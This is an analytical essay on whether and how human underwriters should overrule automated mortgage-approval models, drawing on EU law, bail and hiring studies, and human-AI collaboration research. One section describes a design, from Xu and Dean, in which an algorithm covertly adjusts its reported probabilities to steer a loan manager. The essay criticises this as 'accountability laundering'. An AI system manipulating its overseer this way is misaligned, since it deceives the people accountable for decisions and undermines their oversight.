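In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

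A lender could try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off whatever the software produces. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a related defence used by SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which had argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

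US mortgage recommendations might not meet that test. In 2018 and 2019 lenders approved about two in five of the applications that the AUS did not accept, so an unfavourable result was far from decisive. A lender whose overlay rules out manual underwriting would be in a weaker position, because a Refer ends the application. High agreement between lender and software wouldn't settle whether the test is met, since an underwriter who assessed every file independently would still agree with a good model most of the time.

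The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds duties for the companies that build and use these systems. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits and interpret, disregard or reverse their output. They must also help those people stay alert to *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Lenders must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve every loan.

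The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

### Can people do what the rules expect?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules of this kind wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they make this assumption, although research suggests that people mostly can't catch the errors, and that they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He thinks such policies can also do harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and lets its owners blame the front-line employee when something goes wrong.

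Green wrote about governments, but much of the lending evidence supports him. The underwriters in Freddie Mac's test predicted delinquency no better than chance, and the auto lender's staff did worse than its automated system. The blame problem also arises in mortgage underwriting, because an underwriter who approves a referred loan signs for it under her own identifier.

Some people do correct models well. In the field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, evaluators and an algorithm together did better than either alone, and a tenth of the judges in the bail study beat the algorithm they were overriding. The AI Act's provisions on training and automation bias also suggest that its drafters knew oversight could fail. But requiring training doesn't show that a particular lender's underwriters improve decisions. Green proposes that an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight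 works before relying on it.

Another reply is that correcting errors is only one of a person's jobs. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems may also be there to justify a decision, to treat someone with dignity or to take responsibility, and that the law should specify which job the person has. Kovac may value a chance to explain his time in hospital even if the lender still turns him down. A lender can give him that chance without letting the person he talks to deny applicants the model accepts.

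The OCC's 1997 bulletin nearly met Green's objection. It allowed people to overrule the model, but the OCC expected banks to measure how those decisions turned out and to stop the ones that didn't work. Its weakness was that banks can't use repayment records to test denials, because denied applicants have no loan to repay. A lender could have addressed this by approving a random sample of the applicants its underwriters wanted to refuse. The 2026 guidance lets each bank decide whether to test its overrides.

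## When should a person be able to overrule the model?

An override makes sense when the underwriter has learned something that changes whether the loan is worth making. In studies of people overruling predictive models, most don't meet that standard, though some do. A lender can't easily tell in advance which underwriters will meet it, so it matters a lot which overrides the lender allows and what it records about them.

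### How much an underwriter has to know

Suppose a loan earns the lender *m* if the borrower repays and costs it *L* if he defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit is (1 − *p*)*m* − *pL*, which is positive when

*p* < *m* / (*m* + *L*)

With *m* = 3 and *L* = 27, in thousands of dollars, the limit is 3/30, or 10 percent. If the model gives Paul Kovac a 15 percent chance of default, approving him is worthwhile only if the underwriter's information lowers that estimate by at least a third.

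A favourable fact may not be enough to justify an override, because people who default have favourable facts in their files too. Suppose that of 100 applicants with a predicted risk of 15 percent, 85 would repay and 15 would default, and that 51 of the 85 can document a one-off cause for their late payments, as Kovac can. If nine of the 15 future defaulters can do the same, the explanation is equally common in both groups and doesn't help the underwriter distinguish them. If only five can, she can approve the 56 people with documented causes, and their default rate will be 8.9 percent. The lender then earns $153,000 on the good loans and loses $135,000 on the bad ones. The gain is $18,000, or $180 for each of the 100 files she had to read, which may not cover her time.

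High-side overrides, in which an underwriter denies a loan the model would approve, need stronger evidence than they may seem to. If the model puts an applicant's risk at 4 percent, a denial makes sense only if new information raises that risk to 10 percent, two and a half times the model's estimate. A recent job change that raises it to 6 percent is a warning sign, but the loan is still worth making.

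### Whose loss counts

Insuring or selling a loan changes *m* and *L* for the lender without changing the total at stake. Suppose the lender gives up a third of its profit for insurance that covers most of the loss:

| | Earns if the borrower repays | Loses if he defaults | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender that keeps the loan | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Lender with insurance | 2 | 2 | 50% |
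| Insurer | 1 | 25 | 3.8% |

On a loan with a 15 percent chance of default, the insured lender expects to make $1,400 and the insurer expects to lose $2,900. Their combined expected loss is $1,500, the same as an uninsured lender's.

The distortion can also make a lender too strict. If the insurer or buyer can make the lender bear the loss whenever the underwriter's own judgement turns out badly, the lender again stands to lose 27 on an override, and its limit falls to 2/29, or 6.9 percent. It could then be too strict about loans the model refers while still being too relaxed about loans the model accepts.

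None of these limits takes account of the borrower, for whom a loan can be bad even if it is profitable for everyone else. The loan can help a family buy a home, but if they default, they may lose the home and their deposit and damage their credit record.

### Judges and hiring managers

Angelova and colleagues studied 62 bail judges across 37,855 cases and found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm they were overruling. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. Mortgage lenders showed a similar pattern, reversing 7 percent of favourable recommendations and 40 percent of unfavourable ones. The judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, so their position was closer to an underwriter's than it might appear.

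Judges' skill persisted. If a judge's early record suggested that she would do one percentage point worse than the algorithm, she did about 0.7 points worse in her later cases. Neither a judge's override rate nor her years of experience predicted her skill.

The weaker judges also overreacted to memorable events. After a hearing for a defendant charged with a serious violent crime while on bail, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. An underwriter would make a similar mistake by turning down self-employed applicants for a month because one had just defaulted.

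Evidence from hiring supports the same conclusion on average. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that adopted an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Introducing the test made workers stay about a quarter longer, which was valuable because half of those who left were gone within 99 days, after weeks of paid training.

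Managers made about 22 percent of the exceptions they could have, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green went without a job. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with hires staying about 6 percent less time, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants.

Hoffman and colleagues could also follow some of the applicants managers had passed over, because the firms hired them in a later month. Greens passed over in favour of a red stayed in the job 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Lenders rarely see how the applicants they deny turn out, but they could use credit-bureau records to follow those who got a mortgage elsewhere. Those borrowers would probably be better risks than the other denied applicants, since another lender had approved them.

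The hiring data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would seem to have made an exception. But the result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs. Managers also don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work, since output per hour was no higher where they made more exceptions.

A cap on overrides might have helped at the hiring firms, where frequent exceptions were a sign of poor judgement, though Hoffman and colleagues warn that it could demoralise managers and silence those with useful knowledge. But in the bail court, a cap would have restrained the best judges as much as the worst.

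### Do people and models do better together?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, an AI system, and the two together on the same task. The combination usually beat people working alone. But it did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but clear loss.

The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at identifying birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone identified birds with 81 percent accuracy, which rose to 90 percent with the AI. Their accuracy at spotting fake reviews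 rose from 55 percent to 69 percent with the AI, which was still lower than the AI's accuracy alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves.

Underwriters who weigh credit risk are probably in the same position as the people reading hotel reviews, judging by Freddie Mac's test and the car-loan experiment. Underwriters who check facts may not be, because they can do things like phone an employer, which laboratory tasks seldom allow.

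*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the losses. A person may count again facts that the model has already counted. In this analysis, when the person's information overlaps enough with the model's, advice is never the best arrangement, and either the person or the model should decide alone.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 result and found that only ten had told participants whether their answers were right. Human–AI combinations did somewhat better in those studies. Combinations performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or AI alone when people saw the AI's explanations without this feedback, and 0.30 better when they had both, though the second estimate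 is uncertain. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

This is hard to apply in mortgage underwriting because a default may come years after the decision, and Berger and colleagues note that late or noisy feedback obstructs learning. A lender could instead tell underwriters which of their loans fell 60 days behind in the first year. This measure is cruder, but underwriters would get it while they still remember the file.

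### Over-reliance and aversion

*Over-reliance* means accepting a model's recommendation without properly checking it. *Algorithm aversion* means discounting the recommendation because it comes from a machine. The override rate alone can't identify either of them, since it also depends on how good the model is. Other patterns are more useful:

| | Over-reliance | Aversion | Informed use |
|---|---|---|---|
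| When the model changes for the worse | Overrides barely rise | Overrides were already common | Overrides rise where the model is wrong |
| Recorded reasons | Few, or copied from the model's output | Vague, or complaints about the model | Facts the model lacked |
| Outcomes of overrides | Too few to judge | No better than random | Better than following the model |

US immigration officers' use of a detention tool is an example of over-reliance. The tool stopped recommending release in June 2017, so officers who were judging cases for themselves should have overridden it much more often. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that officers' overrides of detention recommendations increased only slightly, and that supervisors became more likely to reverse officers who chose release.

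People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes. An Accept in the file gives an underwriter similar protection.

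Closer scrutiny doesn't necessarily improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. If a lender audits only bad loans, its underwriters might similarly follow every Refer recommendation during audits.

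### Five ways to divide the decision

| Arrangement | Errors it can correct | Errors it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Free override | Any that the underwriter notices | Needless denials, favouritism and sales exceptions |
| Override in one direction only | Wrongful refusals if she may only approve, or hidden risks if she may only deny | Sales exceptions in the first case, needless denials in the second |
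| Review of uncertain or unusual cases | Misjudged thin files and odd incomes | Slower, less consistent treatment of the people reviewed, while confident mistakes go through |
| Binding model, with people verifying the inputs | False incomes, faulty credit reports and wrong property values | Refusals for reasons the model can't take into account, and pressure to alter the inputs |
| Second look at denials | Wrongful refusals by the model or the underwriter | Extra help for some applicants and not others |

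When underwriters can overrule the model freely, the lender gets the full benefit of skilled underwriters but has no protection against poor ones. It can limit the damage by requiring a substantial reason for each override. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) summarises a 2009 study of four supply-chain companies by Fildes and colleagues, in which small human adjustments to a computer's sales forecasts tended to make them less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. People may make small changes out of habit and large ones because they know something relevant. A mortgage decision is a yes or a no, so a lender can't judge overrides by their size. The closest equivalent is to require a specific, documented fact and refuse overrides based on a slightly different opinion of the same credit report.

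If underwriters can override the model only to approve loans, the lender can check their overrides against repayment records, regardless of how skilled they are. It couldn't check denials this way, because a loan that was never made has no repayment record (the selective labels problem). The drawback is that an underwriter who finds something alarming in an application the model accepted can't stop the loan. She would need a separate power to halt an application when a fact in it proves false.

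Under a binding model with human verification, she could only correct the facts the model used, such as Kovac's income or a debt he had already paid off, and the model would decide again. His time in hospital would not affect the decision unless the model had an input for it. Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected assigned separate parts of a task to people and to AI in advance. They showed a small average gain that could easily be due to chance, so there is little direct evidence for dividing the work this way. On FHA loans, this arrangement would also conflict with HUD's rule against decisions based on TOTAL alone.

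A second look at denials can be combined with any of the other arrangements, but it doesn't catch bad loans that the model has approved. Reviewing only uncertain cases saves time, but it depends on the model flagging those cases correctly.

### Flagging uncertain predictions

Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare two ways to treat a prediction that the model itself rates as uncertain. The software can withhold it, so that the lender decides unaided, or show it with a yellow warning flag. A flagged prediction can lead to four outcomes:

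| Flagged prediction | Lender's decision | Good explanation | Bad explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Deny | She checked and agreed | She deferred to a guess based on thin data |
| Low risk | Deny | She found a real problem | The flag scared her, or she is prejudiced |
| Low risk | Approve | She confirmed the prediction | She ignored the flag, and the borrower later defaults |
| High risk | Approve | She knew something the model didn't | She did someone a favour |

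Sargeant and colleagues worry most about denials of people whom the model rated low risk. Groups with short or patchy credit records will probably be flagged more often, so a nervous lender could penalize applicants because of a warning about the model. They consider withholding the prediction worse, because it discards information and sends those same groups into a slower, less consistent process. Their legal argument concerns British equality law, which differs from American law, but the practical problem would be the same in the United States.

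They are also pessimistic about approving people the model rated high risk, citing evidence that most "lender overrides" are no better than random. That evidence is Angelova and colleagues' study of bail judges, which is still relevant but doesn't measure what lenders do.

Lenders need to define uncertainty carefully. Sargeant and colleagues use *entropy*, which is highest when the model puts the chance of an outcome at 50 percent. If a lender breaks even at a 10 percent chance of default, an applicant with a 30 percent chance is easy to refuse, yet his entropy is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hardest decision is on an applicant at exactly 10 percent, whose entropy is only 0.47. A mortgage lender would do better to flag predictions near its own break-even point and those based on very little data.

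Evidence on whether flags help is mixed. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) suggests that confidence helps more when it better separates right answers from wrong ones. Its participants worked with AI systems that were each correct 66 percent of the time, and they gained more from the systems whose confidence made this distinction better. Underwriters would probably soon start clicking past a flag that appeared on half of all files, or on the wrong ones.

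### Recommendations that allow for the user's bias

If an underwriter misreads recommendations in a predictable way, a designer could adjust the recommendations to compensate. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, give the example of a loan manager who is too pessimistic about likely repayers. When the algorithm reports an 80 percent chance of repayment, he acts as if it were 67 percent. An algorithm that has learned this from his past decisions can report 94 percent instead, so that he acts as if the chance were 80 percent.

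The method works for any applicant as long as some recommendation would lead the manager to the right decision, so it fails if the manager would refuse a certain kind of applicant regardless of the recommendation.

Lowering the scores of applicants whom an underwriter knowingly favours can also fail if he notices the adjustment. He adds the difference back, the algorithm lowers the scores further, and the scores soon convey very little. Xu and Dean show that when the algorithm and the underwriter have different objectives and each anticipates the other, the algorithm ends up conveying only a rough range. Automated underwriting already conveys little more than that, since it gives the underwriter an Accept or a Refer rather than a probability.

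The most serious objection is that this steers people covertly. The loan manager appears to make the decision and takes the blame for it, while the designer gets the result it wanted. Xu and Dean call this "accountability laundering". A mortgage underwriter signs for a manual approval under her own identifier, and holding her responsible would be hard to defend if someone had altered the advice to get her signature. One of Xu and Dean's examples lowers the scores of applicants from the manager's racial group to offset his favouritism. A US lender that did this would be treating applicants differently because of race.

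Their model also assumes that the manager has no information that the algorithm lacks. If that were true of an underwriter, the algorithm should decide. But if she does have such information, an algorithm that cancels out her departures will remove the benefit of that information along with her bias.

In a more open design, the lender shows an underwriter how her past overrides turned out and lets her correct herself. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes another, in which the AI chooses which facts to bring to a person's attention and makes no recommendation. The person makes the judgement, but the choice of facts still influences it a good deal.

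### Records that would let a lender learn

The record of an override should include the model's original output, the final decision, the person who made it and the specific fact behind it. It should also state whether the override came from a failed check, a company rule or someone's judgement, because only overrides based on judgement test the underwriter. Sargeant and colleagues would also record reasons for agreeing with a flagged prediction, to discourage rubber-stamping. The lender then needs to add the loan's repayment history to the record, which may mean requesting it from the company that now collects the payments.

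On some files, the lender could also have the underwriter write down her decision before she sees the model's recommendation. Comparing it with her final decision would show how much the recommendation influences her. The lender could then test whether combining her initial decision with the model's independent recommendation predicts default better than the model does alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which doctors and AI systems did better together because they made different mistakes. Combining opinions would not help if the underwriter's opinions were unrelated to who defaults.

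A lender needs an experiment to test high-side overrides, in which underwriters deny applicants the model accepts. Suppose underwriters want to deny a group of applicants with verified files and a predicted default risk of 4 percent. The lender approves 200 of them at random. If the model's prediction is right, about eight will default and the lender will make $360,000. If the underwriters are right and the true risk is 15 percent, about 30 will default and the lender will lose $300,000. Chance is very unlikely to hide a difference that large. Because these loans already meet the buyer's or insurer's standards, the lender may not need special permission to make them.

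Testing applicants just below the cutoff costs more. At a predicted risk of 12 percent, the lender would lose an average of $600 per loan, or about $120,000 on 200 loans. It should expect 24 defaults, but chance alone could make the number 15 or 33. The test could therefore show that the model is badly wrong about these applicants, but not that the cutoff is a point or two too low. Much of the harm would also fall on the borrowers who default, which is a reason to keep the sample small and exclude anyone who plainly can't afford the payments.

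Judging individual underwriters takes even longer. Angelova and colleagues had an average of about 600 cases per bail judge, yet found most of the estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on. Mortgage defaults are rarer than missed court dates and new arrests, and an underwriter overrides only a fraction of her files. A lender will usually learn sooner which reasons for overriding are good, because it can pool the overrides of all underwriters who gave the same reason.
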